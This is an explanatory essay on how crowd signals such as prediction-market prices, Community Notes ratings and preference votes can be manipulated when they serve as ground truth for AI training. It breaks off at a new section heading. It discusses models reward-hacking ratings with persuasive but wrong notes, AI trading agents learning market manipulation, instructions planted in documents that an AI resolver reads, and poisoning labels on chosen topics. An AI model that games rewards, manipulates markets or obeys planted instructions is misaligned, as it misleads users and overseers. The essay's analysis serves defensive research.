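# How well crowd signals used as ground truth for AI honesty resist manipulation

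## Crowd signals that stand in for truth in AI training

A crowd signal is a number or verdict that sums up many people's trades, ratings or votes, such as the price of a contract on a betting exchange or the score that volunteers give a fact-checking note. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use such signals as ground truth, the answers they treat as correct when they score a model in training or evaluation. In evaluation they use the score only to rate or rank the model, but in training they use it to change the model. In reinforcement learning, for example, a language model writes several answers to a question, a scoring rule grades them, and an update to the model's internal weights makes the better-graded answers more likely. In both training and evaluation, a person who can move the crowd signal can change what counts as the right answer. Manipulation means trading, rating or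 voting to push the signal away from what one believes is right. How far a determined or wealthy person could push it, and how much of that distortion would carry over to a trained model, depend on the signal and on how the developer uses it.

### Truthfulness, honesty and the outside standard

A developer who wants a truthful model needs something to compare its answers with. A computer can check answers in arithmetic and programming. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, places forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability" because the answer is unknown when the question is asked but becomes known later. Other questions never get an official answer, such as whether a politician's statistic misleads. The developer's own staff could decide such cases, but the model would then reflect the judgments of a few employees of one company. Professional fact-checkers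 could also decide them, but Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, describe their work as often slow, limited in scope and lacking trust among large parts of the public. Crowd judgments seem to offer a way around these problems.

Grading a model's answers against a crowd's verdict trains truthfulness at best, and honesty only indirectly. A model is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it believes, even when that belief is wrong. Grading uses only the answer, so a model that states the accepted view while representing something else internally gets full marks, and one that sincerely reports a mistaken belief loses marks.

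The scoring rule connects the two. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and announces p. The Brier score, a standard penalty, is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster therefore expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected penalty is smallest when p = q, and the forecaster does best by announcing their real belief. Statisticians call such a rule proper. Levy relies on this property. Cross-entropy, the other common penalty, also has it.

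If a market price m replaces the outcome, the expected value of (p − m)² is smallest when p equals the average price the forecaster expects. A model that gave the event a 40 percent chance but expected the contract to trade at 55 cents would score best, on average, by answering 55 percent. Training against a price therefore rewards honesty only when the model's own estimate matches the price it expects.

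The same algebra suggests how much manipulation a model would absorb. If someone pushes prices up on some questions and down on others, with no pattern that can be predicted from the questions' wording, the pushes average out and act as noise. If the pushes always favor the same party or company, the best-scoring answer includes them in full. Real training runs stop short of the best-scoring answer, so the algebra shows what training rewards but not how closely a given model would match it.

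### Prices, notes and votes

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if an event happens. If a one-dollar contract on a Democratic win in the 2028 US presidential election costs 52 cents, one can read the price as a 52 percent chance. People who think the chance is higher have a reason to buy, and those who think it is lower have a reason to sell.

In Community Notes, which X (formerly Twitter) launched in 2021 and Meta later adopted, volunteers write and rate notes on misleading posts. If someone posts a photograph of an old flood as if it showed today's, for example, a volunteer can write a note linking to the original, and other volunteers rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays the note only if it gets a high enough score from a bridging algorithm, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree.

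Pooled ratings and votes are the most familiar of these signals inside AI companies. A developer shows a person two chatbot answers to the same tax question and asks which is better. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which predicts human ratings and is then used to score another model's answers. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has been an ordinary part of building chatbots for years. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank finished models using the same kind of vote from visitors.

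Of these signals, only the market price is eventually checked against what happened. The market's resolution, the official decision on how the question came out, determines who gets paid. Raters of notes and chatbot answers judge helpfulness or quality, and no one later checks their judgments and rewards those who were right, so an error in their collective verdict can stand indefinitely.

### Community Notes scores as a reward

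Li and colleagues, who include members of X's Community Notes team, propose training note-writing models on volunteers' ratings of notes. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). The developer first trains a reward model on past ratings to predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft note. The developer then combines these predictions into an expected note intercept, which is the helpfulness score left after the bridging algorithm subtracts the effect of shared viewpoints. This score is the reward for the model that wrote the draft.

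Simulating individual users lets the reward preserve the bridging idea, which a simple average of ratings would lose. If one political camp would love a draft and the other would hate it, shared viewpoint explains most of the approval, so the intercept is small. A draft that both camps find moderately useful scores higher.

It also changes what an attacker would have to do. A burst of false ratings on one note can affect whether X shows that note, but under RLCF the reward comes from a prediction based on the whole record of ratings. To change that prediction, the attacker would need to alter the rating pattern that the reward model learns for some type of user, which presumably takes more accounts and more time. A successful attack would also affect more drafts, including those about posts that nobody had attacked. Li and colleagues do not test this in their paper, which sets out a research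 agenda and reports no trained model.

They name a danger that requires no attacker. A model that learns to earn high ratings could become very good at writing notes that sound balanced and persuade readers but are wrong. They call this "helpfulness hacking", and it arises whenever rated helpfulness diverges from accuracy. They expect the risk to grow as models improve, since a stronger model could assemble convincing-looking evidence for nearly any claim. The safeguards they list against fake raters include checks that each account belongs to one person, limits on any single account's influence, and detection of coordinated accounts. None of these prevents helpfulness hacking, because the raters involved are real and sincere. To address it, they suggest giving raters AI assistance, such as two models that argue for and against a note while the human judges.

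They also worry that a model trained only on the predicted score would settle on one bland, inoffensive style. They would add a reward for novelty of style or research, so even in their own version the crowd's score would be only part of the reward.

Part of this scheme is in use. X presented a pilot for AI note writers together with the RLCF paper, according to heise online's *As moderation*. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts, 24 of them active, in data through March 2026, with humans still doing the rating. These accounts wrote about 18 percent of the notes rated helpful, and so shown to readers, in early January 2026, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true*. It is less clear whether the ratings also train the models. When X began testing notes that an AI drafts and people then refine, Keith Coleman of X spoke of "continuous learning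 from community feedback", according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). That could mean either updating the model's weights or only showing the model past ratings as text. Full RLCF, which uses predicted scores as the reward, is best regarded as a proposal.

### Market prices as a reward

The case for training on prices starts from a flaw in training on outcomes, which don't show how likely an event was beforehand. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a December 2023 question about whether SpaceX would complete an orbital flight by the following June. The flight succeeded in March, so the outcome is 1, but a forecaster who answered 100 percent with the information available in December would have been reasoning badly. The target should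 be the chance of success given what could be known at the time, which Lee, Yang and colleagues call the hidden probability. They break it down by an intermediate event, such as an early test. If the test goes well with probability π, and the flight then succeeds with probability β after a good test and α after a bad one, the hidden probability is (1 − π)α + πβ.

Nobody observes an event's true probability. A market price estimates it with some error, while an outcome is a single draw from it. For one isolated event, the price is usually much closer. Over many similar events, the average outcome approaches the true probability, but errors in the price may not shrink. If the true probability is 60 percent, for example, the average of N outcomes has a typical error of √(0.24/N), so a price that is consistently ten points off remains the better guide until there are about 24 comparable events.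 Lee and colleagues cite US presidential elections, held once every four years, as an example of events with few comparable cases. The argument for using prices is therefore strong for this kind of question, which also gives people a motive to manipulate the prices.

The authors want prices beside outcomes and not in place of them, partly because a model that learns only to match the market will struggle to beat it. They describe several ways to mix the two:

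- A training label can be a range. Danny Halawi and co-workers accepted any forecast within 15 points of the price on the side of the eventual outcome, so with a price of 60 percent and an event that happened, answers from 60 to 75 percent counted as correct.
- The training objective can include a penalty for straying from the price, alongside the reward for matching the outcome.
- The developer can give the model the price as information and reward only the outcome.

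Under the range method, a manipulator who moved the price from 60 to 70 would move the accepted range to 70–85. The outcome would determine only the range's direction from the price, so it would not correct the shift. To reduce noise, Lee and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to markets with few participants. This would reduce the influence of the markets that are cheapest to manipulate, unless the manipulator can inflate the participant count with Sybil accounts (many accounts controlled by one person).

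In a thesis, Levy trained Qwen 2.5 models on prices from Polymarket, a large prediction market. The models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Levy used the 512 questions with the highest trading volume and treated each question's current price as ground truth. The models read a short news summary and wrote 16 forecasts per question, and training reinforced the forecasts that scored above the average for their group. The smallest model improved from −1.66 to −0.42 on negative cross-entropy, where higher is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model, scored −0.62 on the same test. All these scores were measured against the market prices themselves, so they show that a model can learn to match prices, but training on manipulated prices could have produced equally good scores.

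Levy's evidence that models learn less well from outcomes comes from two experiments. In the first, Levy took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage, and replaced it with the result of a coin flip weighted by that percentage. Models trained on the flips got about 65 percent of the original answers right, compared with 75 percent for models trained on the true numbers and 67.5 percent for models rewarded only for formatting. In the second, models trained on real outcomes came to answer 50 percent to every question. Levy conceded in an October 2026 note that these outcome-based results are weakened by a flaw since found in the training method, which harms calibration. Later work suggests that developers who distrust market prices can train on outcomes instead. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a larger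 Qwen model on the outcomes of more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. Its calibration improved by 30 to 40 percent, and it finished ahead of four leading commercial models in the same test setup.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., August 2026) describes the choice between outcomes and market prices as a trade of variance for bias, because outcomes are authoritative but sparse, while prices arrive often but may reflect thin trading, herding or participants' mistakes. Deliberate manipulation can also bias prices. The survey lists several methods that use outcomes as the reward and only one, Levy's, that uses the market price. As far as published work shows, using price as the reward is still at the stage of research on small models. Large laboratories disclose little about their training, so this is only weak evidence about what they do in private.

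### Prices in evaluation and in prompts

Researchers already evaluate AI forecasts against market prices. In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark, AI systems and people estimate the probabilities of future events. About half the questions come from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites. Until one of these questions resolves, the benchmark scores each forecast by its squared distance from the site's crowd forecast of the previous day. After that, it scores forecasts against the outcome. A false price on a slow question could therefore distort the ranking for weeks or years, but not permanently.

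The benchmark has since begun using the market price to adjust scores for question difficulty as well. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis of the benchmark's code and data, explains that the tournament leaderboard takes each forecaster's squared error on a resolved market question and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A manipulated price would shift everyone's adjusted score on that question equally, so it could mislead only in comparisons between forecasters who answered different questions, which are common on this leaderboard.

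Prices can also enter a model's answer directly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reports in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that models in the tournament receive the current market forecast in their instructions. Dominus compared runs of the benchmark's own models with and without that information. Seeing the price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 points on an index where a constant answer of 50 percent scores 50. Models given the price typically scored 68.1, below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it. Because the models gained this much from the price, a false one would probably distort their forecasts too, but the runs used real prices, so the size of that effect is unknown.

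### Who would move the signal, and where

How much someone will spend to manipulate a crowd signal depends on what they want from it. A trader seeking profit gains from moving a price only if others then trade at the wrong price, or if the trader can also influence how the market resolves. That trader could be an AI agent. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) observe that when developers train an agent on its trading results, the market's payoff rule is the reward. They cite pricing algorithms that learned to hold prices above the competitive level without communicating. An agent could learn to manipulate a market in the same way if doing so were profitable.

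The prospect of losing money restrains traders who seek profit, but it is a weak deterrent to those who trade to change beliefs. A donor who buys prediction-market contracts on a candidate to create headlines about momentum, for example, can treat any loss as an advertising expense.

Sincere partisans can tilt a crowd signal without intending to manipulate it. They buy contracts on their favored candidate, or mark the other side's notes unhelpful, out of conviction. They trade under their own names, break no rule, and continue for as long as the conviction lasts, whereas a manipulator tends to leave traces such as sudden large orders or accounts that act in step. Detecting and banning accounts is a sensible response to manipulators but doesn't help with partisans. Correcting the tilt partisans cause calls for a different mix of participants, traders willing to bet against them, or a rule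 such as bridging that discounts agreement within a camp.

Finally, a saboteur manipulates the crowd signal only to make the model wrong or a competitor's model rank badly. They can choose obscure questions that few people watch and limit the manipulation to when the developer is collecting data. Sabotage through a market remains hypothetical because so few models are trained on prices. Human ratings and public votes are more immediate targets because developers already depend on them.

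A manipulator can falsify individual trades, ratings or votes, or multiply them through Sybil accounts. A manipulator can also target the aggregate when the developer samples it. Levy recorded one price per question, and ForecastBench draws up its question sets on a published two-week schedule, so a manipulator would need to hold the price only briefly. Averaging over time is an easy defense. A push of 20 points that lasts an hour adds 20 points to a snapshot from that hour, but less than one point to a 24-hour average.

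The last place manipulation can enter is the settlement. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) states that a market's "correctness hinges on the integrity of the resolution process." Chen and colleagues warn that interested traders may publish misleading evidence or plant instructions in documents that an AI system reads when it settles a question, and that some contracts give people an incentive to bring about the event itself. Training on outcomes alone removes the danger of a distorted price but not the danger of a manipulated settlement, because the outcomes come from the same settlement process.

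Attacks on such different systems can be compared on four measures: cost, size of shift, persistence and chance of detection. Cost means the expected net loss, which can be far smaller than the sum at stake. Someone who buys 100,000 one-dollar contracts at an average of 60 cents, when the true chance is 50 percent, puts up $60,000 and should expect to lose $10,000. For a rating system, the equivalent is the accounts, labor and time an attack takes. The size of a price shift is measured in percentage points. A shift in the score of a note on X matters if the score crosses the threshold for display, although under RLCF even a smaller change would alter the reward. Liquidity, the money needed to move a price by a given amount, links cost to the size of the shift, and Chen and colleagues note that markets remain thin on all but prominent questions.

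The persistence of an artificial price change depends on reversion, the share of the change that later trading undoes, and it matters relative to when the developer samples prices. Detection is more useful before the developer trains on the data. A platform that uncovers a ring of fake accounts can delete their ratings and recompute the scores the same day, but a developer who has already trained on the old scores has to find out which models used them, then either retrain those models or accept the effects.

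## What theory says about the cost and effect of manipulation

When a prediction market's price is false, traders can profit by moving it back toward the truth. How well this protects the market depends on how much it costs to distort the price, which traders are around to correct it, and whether they recognize that it is false. Economists and computer scientists have modeled each of these factors, often simply enough to check the results by hand. Correcting ratings or votes earns no such profit, so their resistance to manipulation depends on how the platform combines them.

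### What a push costs

On some markets, people trade with an automated market maker, a program that quotes a price for any order. A common pricing formula is the constant product rule, which Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) use in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* The program holds y yes shares and n no shares, and the price of a yes share is n/(n + y). When a buyer spends x units of money on yes shares, the program creates x new shares of each kind. It then gives the buyer enough yes shares to return the product y × n to its previous value.

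Suppose both reserves start at 100, so the price is 50 percent. To move the price to 60 percent, the manipulator must buy yes shares until the program holds one and a half times as many no shares as yes shares, with their product still 10,000. The program then holds 122.47 no shares and 81.65 yes shares. The manipulator has spent 22.47 units and received 100 + 22.47 − 81.65 = 40.82 yes shares. If the event has a 50 percent chance, those shares are worth 20.41 units on average, so the expected loss is about 2.1 units, less than a tenth of the amount spent.

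| Push from 50% to | Outlay | Yes shares bought | Expected loss if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10.6 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 22.5 | 40.8 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 52.8 | 87.3 | 9.1 |
| 80% | 100 | 150 | 25 |
| 90% | 200 | 266.7 | 66.7 |

For small pushes, the loss grows with the square of the distance the price moves. The first point costs about 0.02 units and the tenth about 0.4. Anyone who gains from a higher price will therefore find some push worthwhile, and the size of the gain determines only how far they push. Costs are proportional to the reserves, so a market with a thousand times the reserves costs a thousand times as much to move.

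Holding the price at 60 percent costs more than moving it there once. A trader who knows that 50 percent is right can buy 40.82 "no" shares for 18.35 units, which returns the price to 50 percent and earns the trader an expected 2.06 units, equal to the manipulator's expected loss. The manipulator must then spend another 22.47 units to restore the false price. After ten rounds, the manipulator has spent about 225 units. They lose all of it if the event does not happen, and their expected loss is 20.6 units.

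Partial corrections are also expensive to reverse. If the price falls only from 60 to 56, pushing it back to 60 costs the manipulator an expected 1.33 units. That is almost two thirds of the original loss for two fifths of the original move, because the manipulator is buying the most overpriced shares again.

### How a manipulator could make prices more accurate

A well-known theoretical defense of prediction markets is that traders can profit by correcting a false price. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that a manipulator can make prices more accurate on average. They adapt a type of model that the economist Albert Kyle introduced in 1985. In Kyle's model, one trader knows a contract's true value, others trade for reasons unrelated to its value, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders. Let Σ be the variance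 of the contract's value given what the public knows before trading, and σ the standard deviation of the uninformed orders. In the simplest version, the informed trader expects a profit of σ√Σ/2, and the price reduces the public's variance to Σ/2.

If the noise σ from uninformed trading doubles, the informed trader can hide an order twice as large in it and earn twice as much, but the price is exactly as accurate as before. More noise can make the price more accurate only if the higher profit persuades more people to do the research that makes them informed.

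Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who wants the price to hit a target and cares about a miss in proportion to its square. The other traders know the target's average and spread, but not the target itself. They correct for the average push in advance, so it does not affect the price. The part they cannot predict acts like the noise trading in Kyle's model. It raises the return to informed trading, which gives traders more reason to become informed, so average accuracy can rise.

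In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson defended this idea against the worry that fossil-fuel companies would gladly lose money in a climate futures market to weaken support for clean-energy laws. He replied that wealthy manipulators would improve such a market, because the possibility of manipulation improves prices when averaged over everything a potential manipulator might want. But he acknowledged that a particular manipulative trade can still move a particular price if others think the trader may know something and can't tell how eager they are to manipulate. The average improvement therefore matters to a developer who collects thousands of prices for training, but gives little reassurance to someone who asks the trained model about the one company a manipulator cared about.

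The result rests on strong assumptions. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias quotes the paper's list, which includes traders indifferent to risk, unlimited budgets, no trading costs, and a single manipulator whose strength of desire to manipulate is common knowledge. The paper acknowledges that it is reasonable to question how well such models describe real markets. In practice, the result requires traders who are informed or can become informed, have enough money to bet against the manipulator, and know that manipulation is possible.

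There is good evidence that informed traders exist on at least one large exchange. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) analyzed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, a US prediction market, and measured how much informed trading moves prices. It also found that traders systematically bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no", and that the resulting surplus helps market makers cover their losses to better-informed traders. This surplus resembles the subsidy in Hanson's argument, except that it comes from mistaken bettors rather than a manipulator. The study does not show that informed traders would turn up on an obscure question with a few hundred dollars at stake, where the possible profit may not justify an hour of research.

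### Telling a manipulator from an insider

Another reader of the blog asked how an insider could ever move the price if the market neutralizes a manipulator who places the same order. Other traders cannot tell the two apart, so they must respond to both in the same way. *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham, 2014) analyzes this problem with two traders and a manipulator who cares only about the final price. Its motivating example is an assistant professor facing a tenure decision, who would happily lose money to raise the market's forecast of how often others will cite a paper.

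In a numerical example of the model, the second trader would put an event at 50 percent based on their own evidence, and at 80 percent if the first trader really had strong favorable news. Genuine traders have such news one time in five. The second trader also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the first is a manipulator, who would always trade as if they had it. Someone who trades this way is then a manipulator with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 36 percent, so the second trader moves the price to about 69 percent. The manipulator has gained 19 points, compared with 30 without any suspicion. A genuine insider also moves the price only to 69 percent, although 80 would be right. If the second trader instead sees a 50 percent chance that the first is a manipulator, the price reaches only 55 percent in both cases.

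Huang and Shoham show that a second trader who is certain the first is a manipulator ignores the first trader's trade. If the second trader suspects nothing, the manipulator trades as if they had received the most favorable signal possible. Between these extremes, always imitating that signal can be a mistake. If it is very rare, the second trader will suspect anyone who appears to have it, and imitating a slightly weaker signal moves the price further. The manipulator therefore imitates one of the most favorable signals, chosen at random if more than one is worth imitating.

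All this assumes that the manipulator trades first. If the honest trader goes first, the manipulator pushes the price as high as possible, and nobody is left to respond. A developer who records prices at a predictable time gives anyone who trades just before then the same advantage, even on a market where other traders would have corrected the price within an hour.

Huang and Shoham also find Hanson and Oprea's result less surprising than it looks, because traders who know the average of the manipulator's target can cancel it on average. They add that the result does not carry over to market scoring rules, the family of automated pricing schemes they study. To limit manipulation, they propose capping how far the price can move in one turn. An honest trader with moderate news soon stops using the full allowance, while a manipulator feigning extreme news keeps using it, so the market can stop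 once the honest traders have finished. In their simulations, the manipulator was usually the last to finish. The method helps most when no one suspects manipulation, which is also when the price is most vulnerable to it. Someone with several accounts could presumably weaken the cap by taking several turns.

Another approach is to pay people enough to offset their outside interest. Craig Boutilier's version, as Huang and Shoham describe it, adds a compensation payment to the expert's own stake so that the expert again does best by reporting honestly. The organizer has to know what the expert stands to gain and be able to match it. That might work for a consultant with a known bonus, but hardly for an anonymous trader with an interest in an election.

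### Traders who learn from the price

Rasooly and Rozzi model how traders respond to a manipulated price when none of them consider that someone may be manipulating it. Traders have limited wealth, dislike risk and hold different beliefs about the event. When a manipulator raises the price, optimists sell some of their yes shares, pessimists buy more no shares, and those whose belief lies between the old and new prices switch from yes to no. These trades lower the price but may not fully reverse the increase, because traders have to hold larger, riskier bets to correct it.

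The baseline simulation had 11 traders with 100 units each and beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and a market maker with 1,000 shares of each kind. After a push from 50 to 55 percent, the price moved only about 40 percent of the way back, to near 53 percent. With more traders, there was more money to correct the price, and it recovered faster and further. The price was hardest to move when all the traders initially agreed on 50 percent.

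In an extension of the model, traders also learn from the price. A trader with original belief π who sees a price p adopts the belief λp + (1 − λ)π, where λ measures how much they trust the market. The gap between belief and price, which motivates trading, shrinks from π − p to (1 − λ)(π − p). If λ is 0.4, a false price leaves only 60 percent of the original disagreement. If λ is 1, everyone accepts the manipulated price and it does not revert at all.

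Learning from prices is usually sensible because they contain information, but it means that a good record can make a market easier to mislead. The disagreement with Hanson and Oprea is about how traders interpret a sudden price change. In their 2009 model, traders allow for the possibility that a manipulator caused it, whereas a trader with a high λ treats it as news. AI forecasters given the market price in their prompts, like those in ForecastBench, might behave as high-λ traders if they began to trade in large numbers. Rasooly and Rozzi also ran a field experiment, in which real prices reverted only partially.

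### A simulation of large traders

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) studies a wealthy trader, or whale, in an agent-based simulation, where artificial traders each follow simple rules. One hundred ordinary traders bet on an election over 100 time steps. At each step, every ordinary trader receives a noisy but unbiased reading of the true state of the race. The whale ignores these readings and keeps a fixed valuation, which is 10 points too high in the main test.

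They also derive the size of the distortion. In their simplified equations, a trader's order is proportional to the trader's budget times the gap between their valuation and the price. Let the whale have a share ρ of all the money and value the contract at W, while the others value it correctly at η. The price m is stable when the orders cancel:

(1 − ρ)(η − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0, so m − η = ρ(W − η).

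The market's error equals the whale's share of the money times the whale's own error. In the simulation, the whale needed about 40 percent of all capital, or about 67 times the average trader's budget, to cause a meaningful error. The formula gives an error of four points for that share.

The 40 percent figure assumes that the whale overvalues the contract only modestly, trading as if the chance were 60 percent when it is really 50. A manipulator could trade more aggressively. By the same formula, a whale with 20 percent of the money who trades as if the event were certain moves the price from 50 to 60. In the model, this means staking their whole budget, which a manipulator with an outside motive might accept.

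Smart and colleagues describe the distortions as temporary, though they lasted longer when the other traders learned slowly. Herding, in which traders base their valuations on the market price, made little difference to the recovery in small or moderate amounts, but strong herding also prolonged the distortions. When traders relied on the price alone, the market recovered more slowly and began to oscillate.

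Well-informed traders earned more when a whale was present, which supports the first half of Hanson's argument, that manipulators subsidize informed traders. The simulation cannot test the second half, that higher profits attract more traders and expertise, because it holds both constant. Its traders also keep receiving accurate new information about the race, which helps correct the price. That may suit an election with frequent polls. When little new information appears, Rasooly and Rozzi's model, in which beliefs are fixed, is probably more realistic, and so is its finding that part of the manipulator's effect on the price remains.

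### Hostile raters and fake accounts

The effect of manipulating ratings depends heavily on the rule that combines them. Suppose raters score an answer from 0 to 100. Honest scores form a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and hostile raters all enter 100. If a fraction f of all raters are hostile, the mean rises by 50f points. The median rises to the 0.5/(1 − f) quantile of the honest scores, as long as f is below one half.

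| Hostile share of raters | Rise in the mean | Rise in the median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 15.0 | 5.7 |
| 45% | 22.5 | 13.4 |
| 55% | 27.5 | 50.0 |

The median resists manipulation much better than the mean until hostile raters form a majority, at which point they can set it to any value they choose. The mean has no such threshold, because the scale limits how far each rater can move it, but even a small hostile group can shift it.

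The median's advantage disappears when honest raters are divided. If 52 of 100 honest raters give an answer 20 points and 48 give it 80, the median is 20 and the mean is 48.8. Adding five hostile raters who enter 80 raises the median to 80 but the mean only to 50.3. The same five raters would also flip a simple majority verdict. This case is likely to be common because developers use crowds partly for disputed questions.

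A single attacker can supply all the hostile raters by creating fake accounts, known as Sybil accounts. To make up a fraction f of the raters alongside h honest ones, the attacker needs hf/(1 − f) accounts. If 100 honest people have rated an answer, 11 fake accounts make up about 10 percent of the raters and move the median in the table by 1.4 points. If only ten have rated it, the same 11 accounts are a majority and control the median. To estimate the cost of defeating a rule that tolerates almost half of the raters being hostile, one therefore needs to know how many honest raters a typical item gets and what an account costs. Limiting each account's influence does not help if accounts are cheap, so it is very important to check that each account belongs to a different person.

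Fake accounts are less useful in a market. Under the constant product rule, splitting a purchase among 50 accounts costs the same as making it from one, apart from fees. Extra accounts can still get around limits on how much one trader may hold, or make one buyer look like many independent buyers to traders who learn from what others do.

### What a shifted label does to a model

Under a proper scoring rule, a model trained on market prices scores best by giving the price it expects, which is the average label across all the questions it cannot tell apart. If the correct probability is q and a manipulator has shifted a fraction f of those labels by s points, the best answer is

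(1 − f)q + f(q + s) = q + fs.

If manipulation shifts the crowd signal by 10 points on 5 percent of questions, and nothing in the wording distinguishes those questions, the model's best answers are off by half a point on every question. If the shifted questions are instead all the questions about one company, and the model can recognize the topic, then f, the shifted share, is 100 percent on that topic and zero elsewhere. The model's best answers are then off by the full 10 points about the company and correct about everything else.

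Intermediate cases follow the same formula. If questions about the company make up a tenth of the training set and the manipulator has shifted half of them, the error on that topic is five points. The average error over the whole training set is half a point in all three cases, which differ only in how concentrated the error is. A more capable model could be more vulnerable to a targeted attack because it is better at recognizing which questions belong together.

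The damage would barely show in an overall test score. An error of 10 points from the true probability on 5 percent of questions adds 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005 to the average Brier penalty, compared with a total penalty of 0.25 for a forecaster who always answers 50 percent. If the developer tests the model against prices with the same distortion, learning the distortion even improves the model's score.

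Combining this with the constant product example gives a rough cost for an attack. To shift 500 of 10,000 training questions by 10 points, in markets with reserves of $100 each and a true chance of 50 percent, a manipulator would put up about $11,200 and expect to lose about $1,030. With reserves of $100,000 each, the expected loss is about $1 million. Both figures assume that the developer records the prices before anyone corrects them. Levy's choice of the most heavily traded questions would therefore have made manipulation considerably more expensive, but it also left out most topics.

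A developer could also change the training penalty to the absolute error |p − m|, which makes the best answer the median label rather than the mean. If 95 of 100 similar questions have a label of 60 and five have been pushed to 70, the mean is 60.5 but the median is still 60. This protects against scattered attacks but not against one that reaches most of the questions on a topic. It also works only when the labels are prices, because with yes-or-no outcomes, absolute error rewards a forecaster for answering 0 or 100 percent, whichever is closer to their belief.

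### Rewards that need no outside truth

Some mechanisms reward honest answers without access to the correct ones. In peer prediction, a participant earns a reward when their answer helps predict what others say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the idea to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, then estimates it again after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the logarithm of the new estimate minus the logarithm of the old one. If their answer raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.8, they score log 2, or about 0.69. The expert can be much weaker than the participants because it only has to use their answers.

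Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it on pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. They also prove that if everyone shares the same background beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by deviating alone, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, an approximate version of this result holds for large and varied groups.

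Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that these theorems do not cover collusion, which they tested with four participants. The scores favored honest participants when one of the four was deceptive, but favored deception when two or three were. With a much smaller expert model, the scores still favored honest participants when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Anyone who can fill half the places with Sybil participants may therefore be able to make the scores reward deception, at least with some expert models.

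The method also worked unevenly across subjects. The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. It was strongest in mathematics, where a developer could often check answers by other means.

Siddarth Srinivasan and co-workers proposed self-resolving markets, which apply a similar idea to forecasting. According to *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), such a market has a fixed probability of ending after each report, and it pays earlier participants according to how well they predicted the final report. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium. But a group that makes 30 percent of the reports, spread evenly through the sequence, would have about a 30 percent chance of making the final one, and a false final report would reward the group's earlier false reports.

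*Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, shows that a market can easily become collusive when the people who determine its outcome also trade on it. In the paper's model, Alice and then Bob can trade. Both then vote, and the average vote sets the payout. If Bob is likely to trade, Alice moves the price from 50 percent to either 80 or 20 percent under the standard logarithmic rule, Bob moves it the rest of the way to 100 or 0 percent, and both vote to match. Alice stops at 80 or 20 because Bob would earn more by voting against her if she went further. They don't need to speak to each other, and Bob's own information has no effect on what he does. If Bob is unlikely to trade and would simply vote honestly, the price does reflect the expected result.

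The evidence markets of Hossain and colleagues are designed to avoid this circularity by settling on evidence instead of opinions. In their main example, the market is about which language model is best at a task, and traders submit test questions as evidence. After K pieces of evidence have arrived, the market computes the share that supports each alternative and draws the winner by lottery. A higher temperature τ makes the alternatives' chances more equal.

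Randomness limits what a trader can gain by withholding evidence, but it also makes the verdict less decisive. Someone who holds a fraction w of the evidence can change the resolution probabilities by at most w/τ in total across all alternatives, where τ is the temperature. Under this bound, limiting a trader with a tenth of the evidence to a five-point shift on a two-way question requires a temperature of 1. At that temperature, a model favored by the evidence 60 percent to 40 has only a 55 percent chance of winning. Hossain and colleagues reply that the organizer can still read the evidence directly and ignore the random verdict.

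The bound covers withheld evidence but not fabricated evidence. Peer prediction screens poorly for fabrication here, because reviewers who hold bets have a reason to approve only evidence that supports their bets, and offsetting that incentive could require paying them as much as they have staked. Hossain and colleagues instead propose that a language model accept or reject each submission. Anyone who disagrees can stake money on a challenge, and the same model then reconsiders in light of the objection. They concede that this model remains a central point of failure. A developer who used such a market to train an honest model would be relying on another model's judgment of what counts as evidence, and an attacker could target that second model without outbidding the crowd.

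## Experiments that deliberately moved market prices

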